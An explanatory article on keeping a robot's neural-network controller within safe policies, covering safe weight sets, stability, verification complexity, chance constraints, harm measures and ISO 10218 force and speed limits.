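# Restricting a robot's neural-network controller to safe policies

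## The robot controller, its weights and the set of networks searched

A neural-network controller is a program that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. Its response to a reading depends on its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers. Engineers set the weights by running a learning algorithm, which tries out different settings, scores the resulting behaviour and returns a setting that scored well. Restricting the controller to safe policies means ensuring that this algorithm never returns a setting that makes the robot hurt somebody.

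Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, used a robot to explain why this is hard. A neural network controls the robot, and a user wants to improve the network by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a controller by trial and reward. The user would also like the robot to obey Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which the paper shortens to the rule that a robot may not harm a human. The obvious way is to let the algorithm choose only among networks that obey the law, but the user typically does not know whether a particular network will cause the robot to harm a human, and so cannot tell the algorithm which networks to leave out. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, the version published in *Science* in 2019, kept the example almost word for word.

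Asimov's own law is stricter than the short form. As quoted by Stanford News (2019), it also says that a robot may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The short form is easier to satisfy without this clause, since a robot that never moves will usually comply with it but may well break the full law. Thomas acknowledged at the time that the field was still far from guaranteeing Asimov's laws.

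### Weights, policies and the closed loop

A policy is the rule a controller uses to turn what the robot senses into an action. Learning usually changes the network's weights but not its structure (the number of layers and how they connect), so each complete setting of the weights, written θ, gives one policy.

*GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026) describes a neural-network controller for the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Fifty times a second, the network receives 67 numbers about the robot's own body, including the direction of gravity and the position and speed of every joint. It also receives its own previous command and a short preview of the motion the robot should copy. It then computes a new target for each of 29 joints. One version of the controller in another paper, *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), has 3 million weights.

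The command goes to the motors, the body moves, and the movement changes what the network receives a fiftieth of a second later. Engineers call the robot and its controller, acting on each other in this way, a closed loop. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) describes one in detail for a simulated G1. The network computes targets for twelve leg joints and three waist joints, and small local controllers drive the joints toward those targets. The physics simulator then advances the body by twenty one-millisecond steps before the network computes again.

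A ten-second walk at that rate contains 500 commands, each of which depends on the posture that the earlier ones produced. The same knee target may steady the robot in one posture and topple it in another, so no command is safe or unsafe by itself. Safety also depends on the robot as well as the weights, because weights that work on one robot may be dangerous on a heavier one.

### A robot with two weights

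Three million weights are too many to reason about on paper, but a robot with two weights already raises much of the difficulty. Let x be the angle by which the robot leans from upright, and let u be the push that its controller applies. One step later the lean is

next x = a·x + u

The number a describes the robot's body. Here it is about 1.2, an approximate value because a designer has to measure a and will not get it exactly right. Without any push, a lean of one degree grows to 1.2 degrees after one step and 1.44 after two. It passes six degrees at the tenth step and 38 at the twentieth, by which point a real robot would no longer follow such a simple equation.

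The controller is a network with two weights in a row:

u = −w1·w2·x

It multiplies the lean by w1, multiplies the result by w2, and pushes against the lean by that amount. The weight setting θ is the pair (w1, w2). Putting the controller into the equation for the body gives the closed loop:

next x = (a − w1·w2)·x

A single number could replace the product w1·w2. Sontag (2025), in *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization*, studied the same system in continuous time, where x changes smoothly instead of in steps, and defended using two weights. He argued that this shows what happens when somebody applies a neural network without noticing that a simpler rule would do, and that the case is easy enough to analyse to give some intuition for larger ones. Unlike this network, most networks in use also pass the signal through a nonlinear function between layers.

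Even so, it resembles a network in one awkward way, since different weights, such as (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), can give the same policy. In Sontag's version, the set of weight pairs that keep the system from running away is bounded by a pair of hyperbolas rather than by a simple shape such as a box or disc.

### Stability and invariant sets

An equilibrium is a state where the closed loop stays if it starts there. For the leaning robot, it is x = 0, upright. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call an equilibrium stable if the state stays within any chosen distance of it, provided that it starts close enough. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if the state also converges to it.

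A stable system must stay close to its equilibrium after a small disturbance, as well as return to it. They show this with the example of a point moving on a circle with one resting place. A slight push forward sends the point all the way round the circle before it comes to rest again. Every motion ends at the equilibrium, but the equilibrium is unstable. A robot that behaved like this would fall to the floor before returning to its upright posture.

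A linear system that moves in steps is asymptotically stable exactly when all its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its state at each step, are smaller than 1 in absolute value. The leaning robot has only one eigenvalue, the number that multiplies x. It is 1.2 without a controller, so the robot falls. The controller changes it to a − w1·w2, so stability depends on the weights.

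An invariant set is a set of states that the closed-loop system never leaves once inside. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, gives an example in which x changes at the rate −x + x³. Between −1 and 1, the first term is larger in magnitude and x moves toward zero. Outside that interval, the cubic term is larger and x moves away from zero without bound. The interval is therefore invariant, and the equilibrium at zero attracts only motions that start inside it.

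For safety, the invariant set is often the more useful of these ideas. If a designer can find one that contains every state in which the robot might start and no state in which it does harm, the robot will never do harm as long as the equations describe it correctly. Stability is a different guarantee, because a robot arm can hit somebody before settling perfectly at its target, and a walking robot may stay upright for hours without settling at all.

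### What the algorithm searches

Thomas and colleagues write the goal of almost every learning algorithm in one line:

find a θ that maximises f(θ), over all θ in Θ

The feasible set Θ contains the weight settings that the algorithm may return. The objective f gives each setting a score. When a network controls a robot, Θ typically contains every network with a given structure. For the leaning robot, Θ contains every pair of numbers.

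In reinforcement learning, the score is usually the expected discounted return, which is the sum of the rewards the robot collects, with later ones counted for less, averaged over chance. Humanoid robotics still poses the problem this way, as *Humanoid SRL* (2026) does for a humanoid with extra limbs. The search now takes less computing time, but that does not settle which networks to search. *SuperMimic* (2026) trains a policy through a learned model of the robot's motion instead of using the trial-and-error algorithm that has long dominated the field. Its method achieved a higher return than a cluster-scale competing method in less than a thousandth of the computing time, and the resulting controller worked on a physical G1.

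The algorithm can only estimate a setting's score, f(θ), from data. This weakens one possible remedy, which is to leave Θ unchanged and subtract a large penalty from the score whenever the robot harms someone. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best setting from a finite amount of data. Thomas and colleagues point out that, even with the penalty, such an algorithm may return a suboptimal network, which may harm people.

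Restricting Θ is more direct. The designer replaces Θ with a smaller set S, all of whose members meet the safety condition, and the algorithm maximises f over S. *Projected Natural Actor-Critic*, by Thomas, Dabney and colleagues, presented an algorithm of this kind in 2013. It takes an ordinary learning step, and if the step lands outside a given safe region, it moves back to the nearest point inside, measuring distance in a way that suits the learning step.

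They tried it on a crude simulation of the uBot-5, a robot that has to keep its balance, with a conventional controller in place of a network. The controller had two adjustable numbers, or gains, one for the body's angle and one for how fast that angle changes. They made a cautious estimate of the region of gains in which the robot should never fall. When the algorithm kept to that region, the simulated robot never fell. An unrestricted version often strayed outside it, and in one run that they plot, the robot fell four times.

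Restricting the controller can lower its score. In another simulation, the same authors searched for a controller that moves a paralysed arm by electrically stimulating its muscles, and they limited the gains to reduce the force on the upper arm. The unrestricted algorithm scored better. It found a policy that reached the target quickly and with little total effort, but with short spikes of force around the shoulder, which the limits were meant to prevent.

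In both simulations, the algorithm was given the safe region in advance. In 2017, Thomas and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier work had not addressed how to compute this region. They wrote that finding out which settings are safe can be difficult, requires detailed knowledge of the problem and can sometimes be impossible. The 2013 method also needs a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region bounded by the hyperbolas around Sontag's two-weight network is not convex, so a designer would have to use a convex part of it.

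### Describing, checking and searching

The robot example raises three questions that are easy to confuse but can have different answers: whether anyone can describe the safe set of weights before the search begins, whether anyone can check that a given network is safe, and whether a search can stay inside the safe set while it runs.

In the 2017 paper, the task of describing the set falls to the algorithm's user, who the paper says could be almost anyone, from a child with a LEGO robotics kit to a machine learning researcher. Someone who knows more could do it instead, and the paper does propose moving the burden from the user to the algorithm's designer. The group's later web page, UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, goes further and calls it unreasonable to expect "the user (or anyone)" to know which weights in a large network would cause a robot to harm a human. If that is right, hiring an expert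 to read the weights will not help.

The phrases "typically does not know" and "unreasonable to expect" describe the usual state of knowledge, so neither version is a theorem, and Thomas and colleagues allow for exceptions. They accept that users who know the problem in enough detail can restrict Θ with control engineering methods that keep a system out of a predefined set of unsafe states.

Checking one network requires less knowledge than describing the whole safe set. Anyone who knows a can put two given weights into the equation of the leaning robot and see what happens to x. For larger networks, UMass Amherst suggests relying on users to recognise harm in logs or simulations, which they can do even if they cannot tell which weights cause it. This gives evidence about the runs they observe but doesn't prove that the next run will be safe. Thomas and colleagues grant that a user may never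 be able to establish with certainty that a network belongs to the safe set. Their Seldonian algorithm instead uses data to limit the chance of returning an unacceptable network.

A search can end at a safe network and still do damage on the way, so keeping the whole search inside the safe set is a further requirement. In the uBot-5 experiment, both versions of the algorithm reached gains inside the safe region, but only one did so without the robot falling. Every network the algorithm tries must be safe when it learns on a physical robot with people nearby, whereas in a simulator a fall does no damage and only the network it finally returns needs to be safe. The uBot-5 experiment also shows that the search can rely on a cautious estimate of part of the safe set instead of a map of all of it, at least for two gains and a simulated body.

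## Why the safe weights cannot be listed in advance

For the leaning robot, anyone who knows a can write down the safe weights in one line. Each step multiplies the lean by a − w1·w2, and the lean dies away exactly when this factor lies between −1 and 1. With a = 1.2, the condition is

0.2 < w1·w2 < 2.2

If the product is smaller, the push is too weak to stop the fall, and if it is larger, the robot overshoots and swings further to the opposite side at every step. Nobody has written a comparable condition for a humanoid's network with 3 million weights, and the network's size is only part of the reason.

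### The same weights on another body

The value 1.2 is only a measurement, so suppose a could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5. The product must now be above 0.5 to keep the robot from falling when a is 1.5, and below 1.9 to keep it from overshooting when a is 0.9. The weights (1, 0.3) have a product of 0.3, which is inside the old range but outside the new one. The same weights shrink the lean by a tenth at each step if a is 1.2, but increase it by a fifth if a is 1.5.

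If the uncertainty is large enough, no pair of weights is safe for every possible body. For example, if a may lie anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2, the product would have to be both above and below 1.2. Thomas and colleagues describe a similar weakness in robust optimisation, a family of methods for finding a setting that works reasonably well in every environment the user thinks possible. Most of these methods perform poorly unless the user can name a small set of environments that very probably contains the real one.

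The safe set also depends on where people are. Suppose a knock tilts the robot up to ten degrees to the right, and somebody stands on its left, where the robot would touch them at a lean of five degrees. Weights with a product of 2 eventually bring the robot upright, but their first step takes it from ten degrees right to eight degrees left. To avoid contact, the product must stay below 1.7, even though a is still exactly 1.2. Once the person walks away, products up to 2.2 are safe again.

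A list of safe weights is therefore always a list for one body in one set of surroundings.

### Separate pieces and duplicate networks

The weights that satisfy 0.2 < w1·w2 < 2.2 form two separate regions, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Any continuous path between them crosses a point where one weight is zero, so the controller doesn't push at all and the robot falls. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both safe, but their average, (0, 0), is unsafe.

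Each region also has an awkward shape. The pairs (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) both have a product of 1, but the pair halfway between them has a product of about 4.5, which is far too large. The regions stretch to infinity and get thinner as they go. When w1 is 1,000, w2 has to lie between 0.0002 and 0.0022.

*Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (Zheng, Tang and Li, 2021) gives a very similar example with a controller that remembers one number from step to step. Without control, the system's state grows by a tenth at each step. Two controllers with opposite signs both stabilise the system, but the controller halfway between them does nothing, so the state keeps growing.

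They also proved a more encouraging result for linear systems that the controller observes only in part. If the controller has as much memory as the system has state variables, the stabilising controllers form at most two separate pieces. If there are two, a change of coordinates turns one into the other, so a search can stay in the piece where it started without missing a better controller.

This no longer holds when the designer restricts the controller's structure, for instance by letting each motor respond to only some of the sensors. *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019) constructs a problem of this kind in which the number of pieces doubles with every two state variables added. Twenty variables give 1,024 pieces, and the result of a gradient-based search, which improves the gains in small steps, then depends on where the search starts.

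The leaning robot's two regions contain the same policies. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes to a network's weights that leave its output the same for every input. In a network like the robot's, which has two layers and no nonlinear function between them, one such change is to multiply the first layer by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse. For the robot, the matrix is a single non-zero number c, which turns (w1, w2) into (c·w1, w2/c). Choosing c = −1 maps one region onto the other.

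Ordinary networks have duplicates too. Two hidden units (units between the input and the output) can swap places, along with all their connections, without changing the policy. A layer of d units has d! equivalent orderings, where d! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings, and the count for a hundred units has 158 digits.

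Other duplicates depend on the network's nonlinear function. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The designer can multiply everything entering a ReLU by a positive number and divide everything leaving it by the same number without changing the network's output. This doesn't work for units that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, but the designer can flip the signs on both sides of those units. ReLU networks can also have less obvious duplicates at particular weight settings, and *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways they arise. Reordering and rescaling therefore may not remove every duplicate.

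If a network is safe, so are all its duplicates, which have different weights but compute the same policy. A designer can therefore list only one of them without losing any policy. However, because of the duplicates, no simple shape, such as a box or a ball, can contain the whole safe set and nothing else.

### How hard it is to check a network

A complete list would be useful only if a computer could tell whether a given network was on it. Even a narrow version of this task is hard. In this version, linear inequalities describe a set of possible inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the computer must decide whether any of those inputs makes a ReLU network produce a forbidden output. For a robot, it might have to decide whether any posture within the joint limits makes the network command a dangerously large torque.

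*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, presents a program for answering such questions and offers a proof that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of one in polynomial time.

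The claim was right, but both halves of the proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. To show that the problem is hard, Katz and colleagues had turned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. Small groups of units imitate the words "not", "or" and "and", and the output reaches a certain value only if the input satisfies every clause.

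An input to a network can be any number, however, while the puzzle allows only true and false, or 1 and 0. Katz and colleagues had included a group of units meant to reject everything in between. Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepted every number from 0 to 1, and replaced it with units that compute

z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

This is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring z = 0 leaves just the two truth values.

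The other half of the proof has to supply the short piece of evidence. Katz and colleagues used the offending input itself, but did not show that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a record of which ReLUs are active, meaning they pass their number on, and which return zero. Given that record, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. An expanded version of their work, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also proved the bound on the input's length that Katz and colleagues' argument lacked.

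The repaired theorem covers more than the original. The problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with just one layer and a single output. Sälzer and Lange remark that practical networks easily meet the conditions.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible records of active units. Twenty ReLUs can be on or off in about a million combinations, and three hundred ReLUs in about 2 × 10^90. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The theorem describes how the work grows with network size for the worst network of each size, so a typical trained controller may be much easier to check. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and covers one pass from input to output.

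The problem is harder for a robot because it runs its network repeatedly. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved that whether a closed loop can ever reach a bad state from a given set of starting states is undecidable. No algorithm can answer this question correctly in every case.

Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that imitates a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that stores a line number and two whole numbers, called counters. Each line of its program adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The network receives the three numbers and returns their values after the next instruction. Six hidden layers with whole-number weights are enough for this. The robot's "body" stores the network's output as its next state, so the closed loop runs the program. The bad state is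 the program's last line. An algorithm that could always determine whether the loop reaches that line could also determine whether any such program ever stops, and mathematicians proved long ago that no algorithm can do that.

This theorem assumes numbers of unlimited size, exact arithmetic and unlimited time. A physical robot has none of these, because its joints have limits, its computer stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, and a ten-second walk has only 500 commands.

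Limiting the state is not enough to make the problem decidable, though. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) shows that asymptotic stability is undecidable even for linear systems with ReLU controllers, and its proof uses systems that clip every state variable to between −1 and 1. Limiting the time does not always help either. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), safety is undecidable over a fixed time period if the controlled system has nonlinear dynamics, whatever the controller.

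Schilling and Zimmermann found a partial answer for some simpler bodies, including those that switch between several linear rules. A procedure can look for bad states after one step, then after two, and so on. It will eventually find one if the robot can reach it, but if the robot is safe, the procedure may run forever without confirming that.

### Chance constraints

There may be no network that is safe in every situation the robot could meet. A designer can then ask for a high probability of safety instead, a requirement known as a chance constraint. Thomas and colleagues apply it to a robot that will work tomorrow in a world W, which nobody can predict exactly. The safe set becomes

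S = all θ in Θ for which Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here g(θ, W) is positive if the network θ would harm somebody in the world W, and δ is the largest probability of harm that the designer accepts.

The formula is exact, but we need to know how probable each world is to find out which networks belong to S. Suppose the leaning robot has a = 1.2 on ordinary days and a = 1.5 on days when it carries a load. The weights (1, 0.3) keep it upright only on ordinary days. If δ is 0.05, these weights belong to S if the robot carries a load on one day in a hundred, but not if it does so on one day in ten. A designer who has not yet seen the robot's workplace cannot tell which case applies.

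Some versions of the method require less knowledge. One needs only a set of distributions that contains the right one, and another uses samples from the distribution instead of the distribution itself. Thomas and colleagues object that these versions tend to rely on strong assumptions, especially that the objective and the feasible set are convex. The leaning robot's set of safe weights is not convex.

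Sampling is still the more promising direction, because a designer can often collect examples of a workplace without knowing its distribution. Thomas and colleagues' Seldonian algorithm also relies on data, but it limits the chance of returning an unacceptable network, while a chance constraint limits the probability that a given network does harm.

### Why a penalty does not restrict the set

If the designer penalises harm instead of describing S, the algorithm can still choose any dangerous network, but with a penalty. The penalty is the measured harm multiplied by a number λ, which someone has to set. Thomas and colleagues use a small hiring example to show how easy it is to set λ badly.

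An algorithm fits a straight line that predicts job applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. The applicants come from two equally large groups, with average aptitudes of 1 and −1 and the same spread. The résumés are equally informative for both groups, and the algorithm is not told which group a new applicant belongs to. Ordinary least-squares fitting, which minimises the mean squared error, still underestimates the first group's aptitude on average and overestimates the second's. The gap between their average errors is 0.67, and it would remain with unlimited data, because the line with the lowest mean squared error produces this gap.

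Thomas and colleagues then add λ times the gap to the error that the algorithm minimises, and ask how large λ must be to bring the gap down to 0.1. Their 2017 paper gives about 4.9 in the text but 4.0 in a figure caption. The 2019 version has 4.9 in both places. They report that halving this value leaves the gap significantly larger than 0.1, while doubling it makes the gap small enough but the predictions needlessly inaccurate.

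Neither 4.9 nor 4.0 follows from the formula as printed. For a line through the origin with slope s, the mean squared error is 2(1 − s)² + s² and the gap is 2(1 − s), as long as s is at most 1. Minimising the error plus λ times the gap gives

s = (2 + λ)/3, and so a gap of 2(1 − λ)/3

for any λ up to 1. The gap reaches 0.1 at λ = 0.85. Squaring the gap in the penalty would give 4.25, so the published figures may come from a slightly different penalty.

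The conclusion also holds with the corrected number. Halving 0.85 leaves a gap of 0.38, almost four times the limit. Doubling it removes the gap but raises the mean squared error to 1.00, compared with 0.91 at the right setting and 0.67 with no penalty. The calculation was possible only because the example specifies the distribution of applicants, which a real user would not have.

A limit on the gap is easier to choose than λ because it is in the same units as the prediction errors. The right λ depends on how much accuracy the algorithm gives up for each reduction in the gap, which the user does not know beforehand. To choose λ, a robot's designer would have to decide, say, how much walking speed to give up to prevent an injury. Some methods that search outward from a safe controller avoid this by letting the designer set a limit on expected cost instead.

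Even a very large λ gives no guarantee, because the algorithm can only penalise harm that appears in its data. When there are few applicants, a line may show no gap in the sample but a large one among new applicants. In the uBot-5 simulation of 2013, every fall carried a large penalty. Thomas and colleagues report that the unrestricted algorithm soon returned to safe gains because of these penalties, but only after the robot had fallen.

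### Describing part of the safe set

Thomas and colleagues' 2013 algorithm has been criticised for needing the user to supply a safe region. In 2019, they extended this criticism to a method by Le and colleagues. They also considered having a program infer the constraints from users' examples of good and bad behaviour, but found no practical guarantee that the inferred constraints would be any good. UMass Amherst's tutorial therefore advises designers to avoid asking users for the set of safe solutions.

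The arm experiment of 2013 supports the criticism. The researchers were concerned about dislocating a patient's shoulder, but their simulator did not model dislocation, and they had no accurate model of any individual patient's arm. They used limits on the gains as a substitute, and it is unclear whether those limits would have protected a patient's shoulder.

The same paper also gives a counterexample, the PID controller, which is the most common type of controller in industry. It sets a command from the current error, the error's accumulated total and its rate of change. It has only a few gains, and engineers can compute which gains are stable if they have a model of the system. Thomas and colleagues allowed for this kind of exception in 2017.

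This is consistent with the hardness results, which apply to methods that must give the right answer for every network. A designer can keep the networks that are easy to check and discard the rest. *Reluplex* analysed a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system with networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Where an exact answer is out of reach, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. If the set contains no bad state, the system is safe; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Such tools may reject safe networks, but the designer can usually do without a few of them.

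For the leaning robot, a box of weights is enough, with w1 from 0.8 to 1.4 and w2 from 0.7 to 1.3. The products range from 0.56 to 1.82, so every pair in the box is safe for every a from 0.9 to 1.5. The box leaves out the negative region and the long thin parts of the positive one, but the policy depends only on the product, and the box's products cover nine tenths of the range from 0.5 to 1.9. The box is also convex, so the 2013 algorithm could search it.

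A smaller set of this kind avoids the awkward shape and the hardest cases to check, but choosing one still requires knowing the robot's body and surroundings. For example, if a heavier load raises a to 1.7, the weights (0.8, 0.7) at the corner of the box let the lean grow by 14 per cent at each step, and the robot falls.

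## Stating harm so that it can be checked

For the leaning robot, one number could describe harm, because the robot touched the person beside it at a lean of five degrees. A robot arm can hurt the people it works with in many more ways. Suppose an arm at a workbench hands a worker tools from a rack, including a knife and a soldering iron. Each hand-over takes ten seconds and 500 commands. Nobody can tell which weights would make the arm injure the worker, but people know a lot about which positions, forces and events are dangerous. A designer can write this knowledge down in several ways, which differ in who can supply it and in how to check a network against it.

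### Forbidden states and labels on single actions

An engineer who knows the layout of the workbench can list forbidden states, such as every posture that puts the gripper in the space around the worker's head. A policy is acceptable if the closed loop never enters one of these states from any permitted start. This rule allows the strongest kind of check, because an engineer with a model of the arm can look for an invariant set that contains every permitted start and no forbidden state. However, the list can distinguish only what the state includes, so if the state consists of joint angles and speeds, the same states are forbidden whether the gripper holds a cloth or a knife.

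Labels can instead mark an action as safe or unsafe in a particular state. For example, opening the gripper is safe when the worker is holding the knife's handle but unsafe when nobody is. Someone who knows the task can supply these labels without a model of the arm. SafeAdapt, a method for certifying a whole region of weights, starts from labels on states and actions. To check a network, a program feeds it each labelled state and compares its command with the label, without running the closed loop. This check doesn't cover unlabelled states, and its result also depends on how far into the future the labels account for an action's consequences.

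Suppose "unsafe" means that the next command takes the gripper into the forbidden space. The gripper approaches at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 centimetres to stop. It travels 2 centimetres in the fiftieth of a second between commands. When the gripper is between 10 and 2 centimetres from the forbidden space, every command is still labelled "safe", although the gripper can no longer stop in time.

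*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, 2025) looks for states from which the robot will fail whatever it does. The method compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns how actions change it. It kept a real robot arm from failures such as spilling a bag's contents, which would be very hard to describe with joint angles. The computation is approximate, so it doesn't prove that the arm is safe.

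A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how close the arm came to failing. According to *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a safety filter (a program that replaces a controller's dangerous commands) trained on such labels cannot rank two actions by safety until the last moment. With the paper's smoother filter, a real arm completed its task safely 80 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for filters that interfere as little as possible.

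### Labels on whole recordings

Thomas and colleagues ask less of the user, who only marks whether a recording or simulation of a whole hand-over, called an episode, contains harm. A safety officer or the worker could do this without knowing which of the 500 commands caused a cut. In a medical example from UMass Amherst, a researcher marks traces where a patient's blood sugar fell too low, without having to know how that patient's body responds to insulin.

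The algorithm turns the labels into a harm measure. Each episode H gets a score r′(H), which is −1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not. The measure compares a new policy θ with the policy θ₀ that produced the recordings:

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ]

E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. The average of a score that is either −1 or 0 is minus the probability of harm, so the formula reduces to

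g(θ) = probability of harm under θ − probability of harm under θ₀

If the present policy hurts the worker in 2 per cent of hand-overs and the new one does so in 3 per cent, g is 0.01 and the new policy is unacceptable. If the new policy hurts the worker in only 1 per cent, g is −0.01 and it is acceptable. The algorithm estimates both probabilities from the labelled recordings, so the user does not supply them, and it applies a statistical test before it returns a new policy.

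This measure only prevents an increase in harm. If the present policy hurts the worker in 2 per cent of hand-overs, a new policy that hurts the worker equally often is acceptable. A user who wants an absolute limit of one in a thousand needs a different measure, the probability of harm minus 0.001. The general framework allows that, but the reinforcement learning algorithm in the 2017 paper accepts only the comparison with θ₀.

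With a single yes-or-no label, a scratch also counts the same as a severed finger. The user could score worse injuries more negatively, but then a policy could make up for a severed finger by avoiding enough scratches. A separate measure for severe injuries prevents this. Thomas and colleagues' framework allows several harm measures, each with its own δ, the permitted chance that the algorithm returns a policy that breaks that measure's limit.

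Episode labels are easy to collect but support only statistical checks. They do not specify which states are dangerous, so they cannot support a proof that the controller avoids those states.

### A limit on the rate or a ban

Asimov's law bans all harm, and perhaps no policy can meet that demand. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a person who suddenly runs into a stationary robot. A recording would show an injury that no choice of network weights could have prevented. According to UMass Amherst, an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm would be unable to act.

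Recordings cannot confirm that a ban holds, because no number of harmless hand-overs can show that the rate of harm is zero. If the arm completes 300 hand-overs without harm, and conditions stay the same, the user can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, the user needs about 30,000 harmless hand-overs, which would take 83 hours of continuous work at about ten seconds each.

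A ban is more useful when it applies to states, since an engineer can sometimes prove that a modelled arm never enters the banned ones. A designer could ban the harmful states that the model covers and limit how often other harms occur. The proof would still depend on the model, and the rate limit would depend on recordings that resemble the arm's future work.

### Limits on force and speed

Numerical limits avoid some of the trouble with yes-or-no labels, because a measurement also shows how much margin is left. The committees behind ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, have already done much of the work of choosing these limits. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the standard's 2011 and 2025 editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The 2011 edition named four ways for robots and people to work together but gave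 little detail. The 2025 edition distinguishes brief impacts from slow, sustained contact, and it requires whoever installs the robot to measure contact forces and pressures. The limits themselves are in a non-binding annex that serves as guidance.

Two of the four methods matter most for the arm. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the impact small. Speed and separation monitoring slows the robot as a person approaches, so that the two always stay at least a protective distance apart.

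The contact limits come from an earlier document, ISO/TS 15066, and Zanella and colleagues trace them to experiments on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Because they pressed slowly and a moving robot arm strikes suddenly, the document allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second than for longer ones.

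Zanella and colleagues then show how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The robot's moving parts have an effective mass m_R, and the part of the body that they hit has an effective mass m_H. The flesh between them acts like a spring of stiffness k. The robot arrives at speed v, and at the moment of greatest compression both masses move at the same speed. Momentum does not change, so the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring is

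½ · m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H) · v²

A spring pressed with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest permissible speed:

v_max = F_max · √((1/m_R + 1/m_H)/k)

Under ISO/TS 15066, a robot arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, which is half the moving mass plus the load. The effective mass of a human forearm is 2 kilograms. If the force limit were 300 newtons and the stiffness 40,000 newtons per metre, the robot arm could strike the forearm at up to 1.16 metres per second.

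However, a forearm trapped against the bench cannot recoil, so its effective mass is practically infinite and the permissible speed falls to 0.47 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 has no separate formula for this case and adjusts only the force limit. They also report that the document's estimate of the robot's mass is often too high, which only slows the robot down, but is too low in some postures, which makes the calculated speed unsafe.

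The permissible speed also depends on the tool in the gripper. The force limits assume a contact area of about one square centimetre, and for a given pressure limit, the permissible speed is proportional to the area. If an edge touches only a tenth of that area, the robot may move at only a tenth of the speed, or about 12 centimetres per second in the example. That figure is unreliable for a knife, because the pain experiments did not study cuts.

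The calculation is still valuable because it replaces pain, which the robot cannot measure, with speed, which it measures at every step. An engineer can check a speed limit without letting the arm hit anyone. The 2025 edition also treats only a particular application as collaborative, not the robot itself, which makes sense because the same network weights may be safe at one workbench and dangerous at another.

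The standard (ISO, 2025) excludes sites to which the public has access, and Hartmann and colleagues list medical robots, household products and service robots for the public among the exclusions. A humanoid that helps in someone's home therefore needs limits from another source. In any case, pain thresholds from healthy adults may not suit users who are children or frail.

### Rules about the order of events

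Some rules depend on timing. The arm may move fast while nobody is near, but it must slow down soon after the worker approaches. Temporal logic can express this by adding terms such as "always", "until" and "within 0.4 seconds" to ordinary logic:

always (if a person is within 1 m, then within 0.4 s the speed is at most 0.25 m/s)

The speed is 250 millimetres per second, the maximum that ISO 10218 sets for its reduced-speed function. An engineer needs some training in logic to write such a rule, but a program can then check any number of recordings against it without human labels.

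The rule also yields a harm measure. For each moment when a person is within a metre, the program finds the arm's lowest speed during the next 0.4 seconds. It takes the highest of these values and subtracts 0.25. Suppose the arm's speed, measured every tenth of a second from the worker's arrival, is 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 metres per second, and then stays at 0.2. The result is −0.05, so the arm has obeyed the rule. An arm that slows only to 0.3 by the deadline and stays there gets a result of +0.05, which means it has broken the rule. A plain speed limit near people would have rejected both runs, because the arm was moving at 0.9 when the worker arrived.

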